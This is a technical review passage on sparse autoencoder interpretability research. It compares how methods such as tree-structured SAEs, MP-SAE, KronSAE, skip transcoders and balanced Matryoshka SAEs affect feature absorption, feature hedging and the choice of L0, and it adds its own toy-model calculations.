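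Shen and colleagues tested a single such update on a finished SAE. It reduced SAEBench's absorption fraction from 42.1% to 28.1% and full absorption from 38.9% to 27.6%. Explained variance barely changed, and L0 rose by only 0.026. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that knowing a latent's parents helps reduce absorption, because the SAE, its width and its data were otherwise the same.

Most of the absorption remained, however, probably because of how AG-SAE identifies parents. A latent qualifies as a parent only if it fires on most of the inputs where the child fires, but in full absorption the parent doesn't fire on those inputs. The S latent that never fired on "short" would therefore fail the test, and AG-SAE wouldn't detect that anything needed moving. Full absorption did fall, so this doesn't prevent every repair, but it may prevent repair in the worst cases.

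An intervention test gives some evidence that the lower absorption score reflects a real change in the latents. For each letter, Shen and colleagues zeroed the latent that best detects it. This lowered the correct letter's score by an average of 3.91 in the full AG-SAE, compared with 3.23 in a plain SAE. Artificially activating the latent raised the score by 4.79, compared with 4.22 in the plain SAE. Both effects were stronger in the AG-SAE for 21 of the 26 letters. The main latent therefore represents more of the letter than it does in a plain SAE, though the gain is much smaller than the drop in absorption might suggest.

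### Where absorption can survive

A tree protects only a latent's own ancestors from absorption. "Short" starts with S, but it is also an adjective and a word about size. If the tree places the "short" latent under "size", then the "size" latent has to fire on "short", but the "starts with S" latent can still fail to fire. Almost every word has several such parents, so even a perfect tree leaves most of them open to absorption. H-SAE partly avoids this problem, because two top-level latents can each have their own low-level latent for the same word. But nothing ensures that either top-level latent represents the first letter. In a passage about the creator of the Smurfs, for example, H-SAE represented the creator's name with a top-level latent for words that sound like "Pay" and a low-level one for "Pey".

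Shen and colleagues tested features with two parents in a toy world of 24 features. Eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two, and a child could appear only when all of its parents did. Tree SAE and HSAE can't represent two parents, so they got all eight of those cases wrong. Both methods also found the right parent for only two of the eight features that had exactly one. Tree SAE recovered 10 of the 24 features, while HSAE recovered 23 and a plain SAE recovered all 24.

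This experiment doesn't measure absorption, and the plain SAE's perfect result suggests there was little absorption to prevent. In the similar toy model of Bussmann and colleagues, a plain SAE's parent latent stopped firing when its children fired. Running the tree-based designs in that model would better test whether they keep a second parent active.

Latents with several parents also seem to be common in real language models. In Gemma, AG-SAE gave more than one parent to 24% of the latents that had any. One example is a latent for appellants in legal cases, whose three parents respond to appeals courts, to forms of the word "appeal" and to the parties in a lawsuit. The child fired on 99% of the tokens where all three parents fired, but on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent fired. A tree could link this latent to only one of the three parents.

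Absorption can also persist among latents that have no parent, because the parent rule doesn't apply to them. A "short" latent at the top level can absorb "starts with S" just as in a plain SAE. Neither H-SAE nor Tree SAE prevents this, and both rely mostly on their top level. At an L0 of 32, a two-layer Tree SAE has 26 of its active latents in the first layer and only 6 in the second. Latents that lose their parents halfway through training are also no longer bound by the parent rule.

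No one appears to have measured how much absorption comes from these free latents or from latents under the wrong parent, though the data already exist. For each absorbed word, one could check whether the absorbing latent is a child of the main first-letter latent, is a child of another latent, or has no parent. If nearly all absorbing latents were in the last two groups, the parent rule would be working, and the obvious next step would be to improve the parent assignments.

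Finally, a parent may fire too weakly to be useful. In Tree SAE, a faint activation of the time latent was enough to let the latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fire. Grandien and colleagues looked for the same problem in H-SAE, using image encoders instead of language models. Their H-SAE had 361 top-level latents with 16 low-level latents each. Parents always fired with their children, as the design requires, but their strengths were poorly correlated. The researchers call this *soft absorption*, in which a stronger child goes with a weaker parent.

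Poor correlation is weak evidence of absorption, though. If a parent and child concept vary in strength independently, their latents would be uncorrelated even in a perfect SAE. Absorption should make the correlation negative, because the parent's latent fires at the parent's strength minus a share of the child's. A more direct test would compare how strongly the parent's latent fires with and without the child, on inputs where a probe measures the parent concept as equally strong.

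Grandien and colleagues also found that H-SAE's children were almost never more specific than their parents, judging by the similarity of the images that activated each latent. This contradicts the neat families that Muchane and colleagues found in text. The difference may come from the data, since two of the three image encoders produced one vector per image, or from the much smaller top level. Or the families in text may have been unusually good examples.

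## Do sequential and factorised encoders reduce absorption?

KronSAE, an SAE whose latents share parts of their encoder, had less absorption than a TopK SAE in its developers' tests, though the reason is unclear. MP-SAE, which picks its latents one at a time, avoided absorption in a small artificial world, but its developers did not measure absorption in a language model. Neither design rules out absorption, because both encoders can represent full absorption exactly.

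The encoder matters because absorption requires the parent latent's encoder direction to learn an exception, such as "starts with S, but not 'short'". Ordinary and tree-structured SAEs can learn such exceptions independently for each latent. MP-SAE has no encoder directions separate from its decoder directions, and KronSAE's latents share encoder directions.

### How MP-SAE picks its latents

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, June 2025) introduced MP-SAE, named after matching pursuit, the 1993 signal-processing algorithm it uses as its encoder. A companion paper by the same team, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), tested MP-SAE on images of handwritten digits.

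The encoder keeps track of a residual r, the part of the input that the SAE has not yet rebuilt. At the start, r is the whole input minus a learned offset. Each step then does three things:

1. It computes d·r for the decoder direction d of every latent and picks the latent with the largest result.
2. It adds d·r to that latent's activation.
3. It subtracts (d·r)d from the residual.

The encoder repeats this for a fixed number of steps or until little of the input is left. The model uses the same directions to choose the latents and to build the output, so the encoder and decoder weights are tied.

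Each decoder direction has length 1, which gives the algorithm a property called *stepwise orthogonality*. After each step, the residual is at right angles to the direction just used:

d·(r − (d·r)d) = d·r − d·r = 0

The next latent therefore has to explain something that the last one didn't. The residual is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the most recent latent, though Costa and colleagues find that it is often nearly orthogonal to all the earlier ones too.

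They hope this leads to *conditional orthogonality*, in which latents at different levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal but latents at the same level may overlap. The "animal" latent would be orthogonal to the "dog" and "wolf" latents, while "dog" and "wolf" could have similar directions. This follows the geometry Park and colleagues found for WordNet nouns. It would also avoid a weakness of OrtSAE, whose penalty pushes "dog" and "wolf" apart as well.

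### A merged latent can still win

Stepwise orthogonality doesn't prevent absorption. Take an MP-SAE with two latents, one with the parent's direction f₁ and the other with the merged direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2. (This example and the calculations that follow from it are this reference's own.) For the input f₁ + f₂, the first step compares

f₁·(f₁ + f₂) = 1

(f₁ + f₂)/√2 · (f₁ + f₂) = √2

The MP-SAE picks the merged latent, subtracts the whole input and stops. The parent's latent does not fire, which is full absorption. If the input is f₁ alone, the parent's latent scores 1 against the merged latent's 0.707, so the MP-SAE picks it and again leaves no residual. The MP-SAE therefore reconstructs both inputs perfectly with one latent each.

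Tied weights don't help in MP-SAE, although they removed absorption in the simulations of *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*. In an ordinary SAE with tied weights, the parent's latent computes f₁·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 and fires, because it has no separate encoder direction that could keep it off when the child is present. MP-SAE can select the merged latent instead, so the parent's latent can stay off even with tied weights.

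The example shows that absorption is possible in a finished MP-SAE, but not that training leads to it. That probably depends on the number of steps. Let the child's latent have the direction (f₂ + δf₁)/√(1 + δ²), so that δ = 0 means separate latents and δ = 1 means the merged one. The squared error on the input f₁ + f₂ is then:

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
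| After two steps | 0 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0 |

If the encoder can take only one step, the error falls steadily as δ rises, so training favours absorption, much as it does in a TopK SAE with too small a budget. With two steps, separate latents and a merged latent are equally good, and anything in between is slightly worse. Training would then push a small amount of absorption back towards zero, but it would not undo a complete merger. Real activations may be closer to the one-step case, because many features must share a limited number of steps.

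The middle of the table also shows that stepwise orthogonality doesn't prevent MP-SAE from selecting non-orthogonal latents. At δ = 0.5, it selects the child's latent and then the parent's, even though their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.447. This is possible because the first step makes only the residual orthogonal to the child's latent and doesn't restrict which latent is selected next to those orthogonal to it.

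### What the tree experiment tested

The main evidence that MP-SAE handles hierarchies comes from a toy model with 20 features, adapted from Bussmann and colleagues. Eleven features are parents, and three of these have three children each. Every input contains exactly one parent. If that parent has children, one of them is also present 60% of the time. Feature strengths vary around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Inputs contain 1.36 features on average.

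When features at the same level did not overlap, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs found the right active latents but showed partial absorption: the parents' latents fired too weakly whenever a child was present. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided this but failed in two of the four runs shown, and its latents for siblings pointed partly away from each other. MP-SAE recovered every direction and activation exactly.

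MP-SAE recovered the overlap between siblings when features at the same level had a correlation of 0.3, but only partly at 0.6. At 0.9 all four designs did worse, and MP-SAE kept parents and children apart but no longer matched the similarity between siblings. *From Flat to Hierarchical* scores the SAEs by how closely the correlations between their decoder directions match the true ones, separately within and across levels. It doesn't report an absorption rate or fraction.

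In this comparison, only MP-SAE had tied weights, and tying alone may be enough to prevent absorption in such a small world. An ordinary SAE with tied weights would have been a useful baseline.

The other weakness is that the comparison didn't hold MP-SAE to the same sparsity as its rivals. Costa and colleagues held the three other SAEs to an L0 of 1.36, but let MP-SAE continue until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or its set of active latents stopped changing. MP-SAE therefore gained nothing from merging features to use fewer latents. Merging would have made its reconstruction worse, because one merged latent can't represent two strengths that vary separately. By this reference's calculation, merging would leave about 1% of the input's squared length unexplained on inputs with both features, while separate latents would leave nothing unexplained.

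MP-SAE's success here is therefore weak evidence about absorption under sparsity pressure, and MP-SAE didn't repeat that success on the much larger artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*. A fairer test would limit MP-SAE to fewer steps than an input has features.

### Overlapping directions that never fire together

On real activations, the two papers measure reconstruction and overlap but not absorption. MP-SAE explained more variance than other SAEs at comparable sparsity on four image models. Its reconstructions also keep improving if it takes more steps than in training, whereas a TopK SAE's can get worse if it uses more latents than in training. Extra steps wouldn't fix the absorption in the example above, because the residual is already zero after the first step.

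The overlap results are more relevant. Costa and colleagues measure overlap with the Babel function, which adds up how much one direction overlaps with a group of others. On handwritten digits, the directions in MP-SAE's full dictionary overlapped more than those in the other SAEs' dictionaries, but the latents it picked for the same image overlapped less. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the same pattern for image models and for a four-layer language model trained on children's stories.

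The papers' interpretation of this as conditional orthogonality is plausible, but absorption would produce the same pattern. In the example, the parent's latent and the merged latent have a cosine similarity of 0.707 and never fire on the same input. The Babel scores can't distinguish the two explanations, but the first-letter task could.

The order in which MP-SAE picks latents may also be a problem for first letters. On digits, it first picks latents that look like whole digits and later adds pen strokes, because the coarse latents are the strongest. For first letters, the specific latent can be stronger than the general one, as with "short" in the Gemma Scope SAE. MP-SAE would then probably pick the specific latent first, removing any part of the S direction it contained from the residual before the general latent could be picked.

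The sequential encoder is also slow if implemented directly, because every step compares the residual with every latent. In the experiment on children's stories, this took 100 rounds of comparison per token instead of one.

### How KronSAE shares its encoder

*Train Sparse Autoencoders Efficiently by Utilizing Features Correlation* (Kurochkin, Aksenov et al., 2025) introduces KronSAE, which is designed mainly to reduce the compute the encoder needs. KronSAE divides the latents into h groups called heads. Each head has m *base* units and n *extension* units, together called pre-latents. A pre-latent works like a latent in a ReLU SAE, with its own encoder direction, but it has no decoder direction.

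Every pair of a base and an extension in the same head forms one latent. If the base fires at p and the extension at q, the latent's activation is

z = √(pq) if p and q are both above zero, and 0 otherwise

Kurochkin and colleagues call this function mAND because it behaves like a logical AND. The square root keeps the activation on the same scale as its inputs, so two pre-latents of 4 give a latent of 4 rather than 16. The SAE then keeps the k strongest latents across all heads, as in TopK. Each latent has its own decoder direction.

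A head with m = n = 4 makes 16 latents from 8 encoder directions. An SAE with 32,768 such latents therefore needs 16,384 encoder directions, half as many as a standard SAE of the same size.

In one head of an SAE for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a base fired on three unrelated things: the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual concepts. Combining it with an extension for regional terms gave a latent for directions and regions, and combining it with an extension for spiritual concepts gave a latent for spirituality. These look like true intersections. But combining it with an extension for names and abbreviations gave a latent for steroids and hormones, which no one would expect from either part.

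### What KronSAE does to absorption

Kurochkin and colleagues report three SAEBench measures: the absorption fraction, the full-absorption score and the number of main latents per letter. In the first version of the paper, on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, KronSAE had less absorption than a TopK SAE on both absorption measures at every L0 from 16 to 256. The number of main latents was about the same, so KronSAE didn't get its lower scores by splitting letters across more latents. A revised version reports the same three measures on Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values of 8, 16, 32 and 64.

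The paper shows the scores as charts and its text gives only their direction, so it is hard to compare KronSAE's improvement with the reductions of more than half that OrtSAE and C²R achieved. But the two absorption measures agree, which suggests that KronSAE doesn't just turn full absorption into partial absorption.

Kurochkin and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the lower absorption. One is that the AND gate lets each latent activate only when both of its pre-latents are active, which stops a broad pre-latent from taking over a more specific concept. The other is that heads separate concepts, so a latent for "elephant" in one head can't fully absorb "starts with E" in another.

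Both arguments have problems. The argument about the gate concerns a broad concept taking over a specific one, but in absorption the specific latent takes over part of the general one. The heads all write to the same output and compete for the same k places, and nothing in the formulas stops an "elephant" latent from supplying the direction of "starts with E", whichever head it is in. Kurochkin and colleagues also found that latents in the same head are more strongly correlated than latents in different heads. A parent and child that often occur together might therefore end up in the same head, where separation between heads can't prevent absorption.

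A head with one base and two extensions is enough to represent full absorption. In this example, which is again this reference's own, the base has the encoder direction f₁, and the extensions have f₁ − f₂ and f₂:

| Input | Base | Extension for parent | Extension for child | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the child's latent writes f₁ + f₂, the SAE reconstructs both inputs perfectly, using one active latent for each. (With decoder directions of length 1, the child's latent would have to fire at √2, which requires its extension to fire at 2.) The exception for the child is now in an extension instead of the latent's own encoder direction. The gate ensures the base is active when the child's latent fires, but unlike the parent rule in a tree, it doesn't require the parent's latent to be active.

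KronSAE may reduce absorption for a simpler reason. Its latents share pre-latents, so turning one latent off on a particular word can turn off others too. With m = n = 4, each pre-latent feeds four latents. If a pre-latent stops firing on "short", none of its four latents fire on that word, including any that are needed there. An ordinary SAE can turn off its "starts with S" latent on "short" without affecting any other latent.

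KronSAE may also behave like a narrower SAE, because it has fewer encoder directions for picking out specific words. Narrower SAEs have less absorption in every design that SAEBench tested. A TopK SAE with 16,384 latents would be a good baseline for testing this, since it has as many encoder directions as a KronSAE with 32,768 latents and m = n = 4.

### What the sharing costs

Under either explanation, larger m and n should reduce absorption more, because more latents share each pre-latent. But they also worsen reconstruction. With 32,768 latents, explained variance fell from 83.4% for m = 2 and n = 4 to 82.2% for m = 4 and n = 8. Kurochkin and colleagues similarly warn that SAEs with many small heads reconstruct better but may be more prone to absorption and splitting.

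The cost can be close to zero. In the revised paper's comparison of activation functions, KronSAE with TopK explained slightly more variance than a plain TopK SAE:

| Explained variance | L0 = 32 | L0 = 50 | L0 = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.852 |
| KronSAE with TopK | 0.814 | 0.840 | 0.853 |
| JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| KronSAE with JumpReLU | 0.790 | 0.817 | 0.828 |

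With JumpReLU, the shared encoder lowers explained variance by about two percentage points. Across layers and models, Kurochkin and colleagues find that KronSAE matches TopK when m = 1, while other settings change the explained variance only a little. But an SAE with m = 1 has slightly more encoder directions than a plain SAE of the same width, because every latent has its own extension and each head adds a base. It can store an exception for "short" in the extension of a single latent without affecting the others. Reconstruction at m = 1 is therefore a poor guide to how much reconstruction worsens when absorption is reduced. A useful comparison would report absorption and explained variance for the same settings of m and n.

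KronSAE needs less computation per training step than a TopK SAE, so it can train on more text with the same total computation. When given the computation a TopK SAE uses to train on 100 million tokens, KronSAE explained up to 4.3% more variance. At a billion tokens, the advantage had disappeared. KronSAE is therefore attractive for short training runs, whether or not it reduces absorption.

### Skip transcoders

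A transcoder uses its latents to predict the output of one of the language model's MLP layers from that layer's input, rather than to reconstruct its own input. (An MLP layer processes each token's vector separately.) In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) added a linear path from input to output that bypasses the latents, and called the result a skip transcoder.

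They found no clear change in absorption. The table averages their SAEBench scores over the layers that they tested (the averages are this reference's own):

| | Layers tested | SAE | Skip transcoder | Layers where the skip transcoder had less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 30.0% | 31.4% | 3 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 32.0% | 40.8% | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 45.1% | 46.1% | 2 |

The change in absorption varies widely by layer. On Llama, it fell from 80.7% to 4.7% at layer 0 but rose from 0.1% to 52.0% at layer 14. Paulo and colleagues call the results noisy and say that transcoders can show absorption as much as SAEs do. They didn't expect transcoders to reduce it, since a transcoder is trained on a different target from an SAE but has the same kind of sparse latents.

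Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. The SAE's latents respond to the output of the MLP layer and the transcoder's to its input, and first-letter information may be stronger in one than in the other. The transcoder's linear path can also carry some of that information without any latent firing. The SAEs were also a poor baseline on Gemma, where they explained only 17% to 22% of the variance in their target, compared with 67% to 82% for the skip transcoders.

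## When absorption falls, does the error reappear elsewhere?

At least some of the error reappears. The nested training that protects general latents in a Matryoshka SAE also causes feature hedging, in which a latent takes on parts of other features that correlate with its own. Raising L0 also lowers absorption, but beyond some point it makes latents mix concepts. Absorption scores measure neither problem, so a change can improve the score while damaging the same latents in another way. The new error may still be smaller than the absorption it replaces, since Matryoshka SAEs learned more accurate latents than four other designs on artificial data with known features.

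### Why a narrow SAE hedges

Absorption needs one latent for the parent and another for the child. If the SAE is too narrow to give the child a latent, training produces a different error, which Chanin and two co-authors describe in *Feature Hedging*. They trained a single-latent SAE on two features. The parent occurred on 25% of inputs, and the child on a fifth of those. The latent should have matched only the parent, but it also pointed partly towards the child, whose component was about a quarter as large as the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder.

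Squared error causes this mixing because it penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total. If the parent latent includes none of the child feature, the reconstruction leaves out the child entirely whenever it appears. Including a little of the child reduces that error but adds a small one on inputs with only the parent.

A short calculation, which is this reference's own, gives the size of the effect. Let the latent have the direction f₁ + af₂, scaled to length 1, in both encoder and decoder. If q is the share of the parent's inputs that also contain the child, and both features have strength 1, the expected squared error is lowest when

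qa² + (1 − q)a − q = 0

For q = 0.2 this gives a = 0.236, close to the quarter that the trained SAE arrived at. The expected squared error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. Other cases, including one with a stronger child, come out as follows:

| Share of the parent's inputs with the child | Child's strength relative to the parent | Child's component relative to the parent's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.62 |
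| 20% | 1 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.07 |

Hedging is worst for common child features. "Short" makes up a small share of S-words, so hedging would mix very little of the "short" feature into a "starts with S" latent, but absorption can stop that latent from firing on "short" at all.

A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help when the child feature never appears without its parent, because including some of the child in the latent doesn't make it fire more often. The penalty did help when the second feature could also occur alone, because the mixed latent then fired on extra inputs. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a *negative* amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty again made no difference. Adding a second latent fixes both non-hierarchical cases, but makes absorption possible in the hierarchical one.

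### Opposite signs

Absorption and hedging push the parent's latent in opposite directions:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction of the parent's latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ + af₂ |
| Decoder direction of the parent's latent | f₁ | f₁ + af₂ |
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Squared error with too few latents |
| In a wider SAE | Worse | Better |

So a narrower SAE may absorb less only because it hedges more.

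The first-letter metrics can't detect when hedging replaces absorption. In the single-latent example, the hedged latent fires at 1.20 when both features are present and supplies 1.17 of the parent's direction (this reference's own figures). The 2024 metric counts no absorption because the latent fired. SAEBench's default score is also zero, because the main latent supplies more of the parent than the input contains. The latent still detects the parent, but how strongly it fires now depends on the child. Using it to steer the language model will also add some of the child.

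### Measuring hedging in language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so *Feature Hedging* measures the error indirectly. If old latents contain parts of features that have no latent of their own, adding latents for those features should remove those parts from the old latents. The researchers trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained for another 250 million. They also kept training a copy without the new latents. The *hedging degree* is how much the old latents' decoder directions differ between the two versions along the directions of the new latents, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions. It uses decoder directions because absorption should leave the parent's decoder unchanged.

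On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging degree was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, which fits the finding that an L1 penalty discourages some kinds of mixing. A very low L0 increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than a narrow width did.

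In one example, researchers added a latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent learned to fire on references to CSS files in HTML code. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link CSS files. The "rel" latent appears to be a parent whose direction had included part of its child, the CSS feature.

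The trend with width is convincing, but an SAE without hedging might not score exactly zero. New latents learn directions in which activations vary a lot, and old latents probably shift more along such directions than along random ones, even without hedging. This could explain part of the small remaining score at 65,536 latents.

### What nesting costs

The first block of a Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the input without help from later latents, so it faces the same constraint as a very narrow SAE. Before the hedging paper, Chanin reported in a comment on Noa Nabeshima's post *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that a narrow SAE doesn't learn clean parents. The case for nesting assumes that it does, and that later latents then create no pressure to change them.

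Chanin's toy world had a parent feature on 30% of inputs and two child features, each present on 40% of the parent's inputs and never together. In a Matryoshka SAE, the parent's latent gained a positive component of each child, and each child's latent gained a negative component of the other child. An ordinary SAE with one latent learned the same mixture for the parent. By the same kind of calculation as above, each child's component in that mixture would be about 43% of the parent's. Chanin cautioned that features in real language models may occur together less often than in the toy world, which would make the problem milder.

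Nabeshima's explanation also accounts for the negative components. Some of the nested reconstructions include the parent's latent but not the child's, so training pushes the parent's latent to represent a little of every child. When a child's latent is included, it has to cancel the parts of the parent's latent that represent its siblings. Including every possible block size in each training step didn't remove the mixing.

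Whether all of this counts as an error is debatable. Nabeshima notes that the inputs in Chanin's world form three clusters that lie close together, and a latent for "one of these three" would naturally include some of each child feature. Such a latent describes the data reasonably well, but it isn't the parent feature. A method that misses known features in a world this simple gives little assurance that it will find the right ones in a language model.

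The comments on the post also describe a case where nesting may not prevent absorption. Suppose a parent feature occurs on 30% of inputs at strength 2, and its child on 15% at strength 10. Leaving out the parent adds 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the expected squared error, while leaving out the child adds 0.15 × 10² = 15. The SAE may therefore learn the child first and put some of the parent into the child's latent. This could matter for strong, specific latents such as the one for "short", although a single word occurs on far fewer than 15% of inputs.

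### Balancing the two errors

The two errors have opposite signs in the encoder, so the right mix of the two pressures might cancel them. *Feature Hedging* tests this with a *balance Matryoshka SAE*, which multiplies the squared error of each nested reconstruction by its own weight β. This is an ordinary Matryoshka SAE when every β is 1, and a plain SAE when β is 0 for all but the full reconstruction.

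The toy world has one parent, present on 25% of inputs, and three children, each present on 15% of the parent's inputs. The SAE has four latents, and the inner block contains only the parent's. The researchers started it at the correct solution to see which way training would move it:

| Weight on the inner reconstruction | Children's components in the parent's encoder |
|---|---|
| β = 0 | Negative (absorption) |
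| β = 0.25 | Close to zero |
| Inner reconstruction alone trains the parent's latent | Positive (hedging) |

When the three children were equally common, the SAE recovered all four features almost perfectly at β = 0.25. When they occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight β worked well for all three. The best value, 0.17, left slight absorption of one child and slight hedging of the most common one. The paper suggests that a separate weight for each latent might do better, but doesn't test this.

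The language model experiment used BatchTopK SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 32,768 latents in five nested blocks and an L0 of 40. The outermost reconstruction had a weight of 1, and each smaller reconstruction's weight was the next larger one's multiplied by a fixed number. With a multiplier of 0.75, the smallest block, which had 128 latents, had a weight of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. The researchers trained ten seeds for every multiplier, far more than in most work on absorption.

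A multiplier of about 0.75 beat both the plain SAE and the ordinary Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and Targeted Probe Perturbation, but Spurious Correlation Removal scores were better at higher multipliers. The researchers can't explain why the two intervention scores disagree, since both should measure the same thing. Chanin later audited both scores and found them unreliable, so the sparse probing result is better evidence.

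The SAE still scored well on absorption at 0.75. The paper plots the curve without giving numbers, so we can't tell how much the lower weights reduced protection against absorption. The reported scores don't include hedging degree either. Less hedging could plausibly explain the better probing, but the experiment doesn't confirm it.

A post version of *Feature Hedging* proposes a different reconstruction loss, called snap loss, to address hedging directly. It solved hedging in toy models but failed when features were too strongly correlated or too many were correlated at once, which is probably normal in a language model.

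### Raising L0 too little or too far

Raising L0 to reduce absorption also improves the latents, up to a point. *Sparse but Wrong* tests the effect of a wrong L0 in toy worlds where the right one is known. In the simplest world, each of five features occurs on 40% of inputs, so the average input contains two. One feature correlates with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included some of the correlated feature, with the same sign as the correlation. This SAE started from the correct solution, so training must have moved it away.

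The cause resembles hedging. If too few latents can fire, some features in the input go unrepresented, and a latent can make up for some of the loss by including part of a feature that often occurs with its own. In a larger toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. For a case with two features, the paper proves that the correct solution isn't even a local minimum when L0 is too low.

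Setting L0 too high causes a different kind of damage. At an L0 of 18 instead of the correct 11, some latents mixed features but many remained correct, while at 5 every latent was affected. The mixing at high L0 probably happens because an SAE with more active latents than it needs can reconstruct an input equally well in many ways, so the loss no longer favors the true features. This damage is also easier to undo. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 during training learned the right features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 did not fully recover.

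To find the right L0 for a language model, the paper uses the average overlap of decoder directions,

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, which is why this overlap, measured by c_dec, was lowest at the true L0 in the toy worlds. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, c_dec rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing also worked best around that L0. At Gemma's layer 12, c_dec was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and around 250 to 300 for JumpReLU.

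The method is better at showing that L0 is too low than at finding the best value. For Gemma's layer 5, the curve was almost flat over a wide range, and there may not be a single best value. At an L0 of 750, the pattern at layer 12 suggested that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK at a high L0, possibly because it sets a separate threshold for each latent.

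On this evidence, the drop in absorption that comes with a higher L0 is partly a real improvement. Dvořák's measurements on Gemma's layer 12 covered L0s from 22 to 445. Most of that range is below or near the L0 where c_dec is lowest, so mixing probably fell along with absorption at first. The match is only approximate because narrower SAEs have a lower correct L0. In the world with 50 features, it was about 7.6 for an SAE with 25 latents. Adaptive Temporal Masking, however, has an L0 more than ten times the apparent optimum for that layer, and a BatchTopK SAE already showed widespread mixing at an L0 of 2,000. The method's very low absorption is therefore little evidence of whether its latents are good.

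Most comparisons of absorption remedies use an L0 between 20 and 130. If the right value for Gemma is nearer 200, then mixing features would have improved reconstruction in those comparisons, for both the remedy and its baseline. An SAE that kept features separate would reconstruct worse than its baseline, as the correct SAE did in the toy model, so a small loss of explained variance is weak evidence against a remedy.

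*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post on the same problem, describes an attempt to avoid the choice by adding two squared errors, one at a low L0 and one at a high L0. With enough weight on the high-L0 error, an SAE in a toy model recovered the true features. Like the balanced Matryoshka SAE, this method combines two losses whose opposite faults offset each other, but the post reports testing it only in a toy model.

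### Testing against known features

Toy worlds with five or fifty features leave open which error matters more at a realistic scale. SynthSAEBench, the artificial data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, can help to settle this with its 16,384 known features. It generates each activation vector in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every feature, with some correlation between the numbers. A feature occurs if its number exceeds a threshold, which the benchmark sets so that the commonest feature has a base rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%.
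2. Remove every child whose parent is absent. If several children of one parent remain, keep one at random.
3. Give each remaining feature a random strength, and make a child stronger when its parent is strong.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength, and add up the results in a space of 768 dimensions.

The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with four levels including the root and four children per parent, for a total of 10,880 features. An average vector contains 34 features. The average cosine between each feature's direction and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15.

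Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples. They used L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each. They made the SAEs narrower than the number of features because they expect any SAE for a language model to be narrower too. They report explained variance and two scores for the latents. The first is the F1 of each latent as a detector of the feature it most resembles, averaged over latents. The second, the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features when they are paired one to one.

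Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC but poor explained variance. MP-SAE, which picks its latents one at a time, had the best explained variance but poor F1 and MCC. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were very close to each other and fell in between on all three metrics. SAEs with an L1 penalty did poorly on all three in a version with deeper trees, though they had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely. Even the highest F1, about 0.88 for Matryoshka, was well below the 0.974 average for linear probes trained on the correct labels.

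### Why better reconstruction went with worse latents

MP-SAE's result seems to come from overlap between features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, which increases the overlap, explained variance fell for every other design but rose for MP-SAE, while MP-SAE's F1 and MCC dropped. With more overlap, MP-SAE can more easily find a latent that matches the part of the input not yet reconstructed, whether or not that latent's feature is present. An ordinary encoder chooses all its latents at once from the original input, so it can't select latents to fit the remainder.

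Correlations between features have a similar but weaker effect. Stronger correlations made latents slightly less accurate, and they raised explained variance for most designs, as we would expect if SAEs reduce reconstruction error by mixing features that occur together.

### Does SynthSAEBench measure absorption?

It has no separate score for absorption or hedging, and its two scores for latents, F1 and MCC, respond to them differently. In the earlier example, the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%. Under full absorption, the parent's latent misses a fifth of its cases, so its F1 is 0.889. Its decoder direction is perfect, but the child's has a cosine of only 0.707 with the true child. Under hedging, the single latent fires on exactly the right inputs, so its F1 is 1, and its cosine with the parent is 0.973. These figures are this report's own calculations. F1 therefore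 doesn't detect hedging within a strict hierarchy, and MCC penalises it only lightly. F1 does fall if the child can also occur without the parent.

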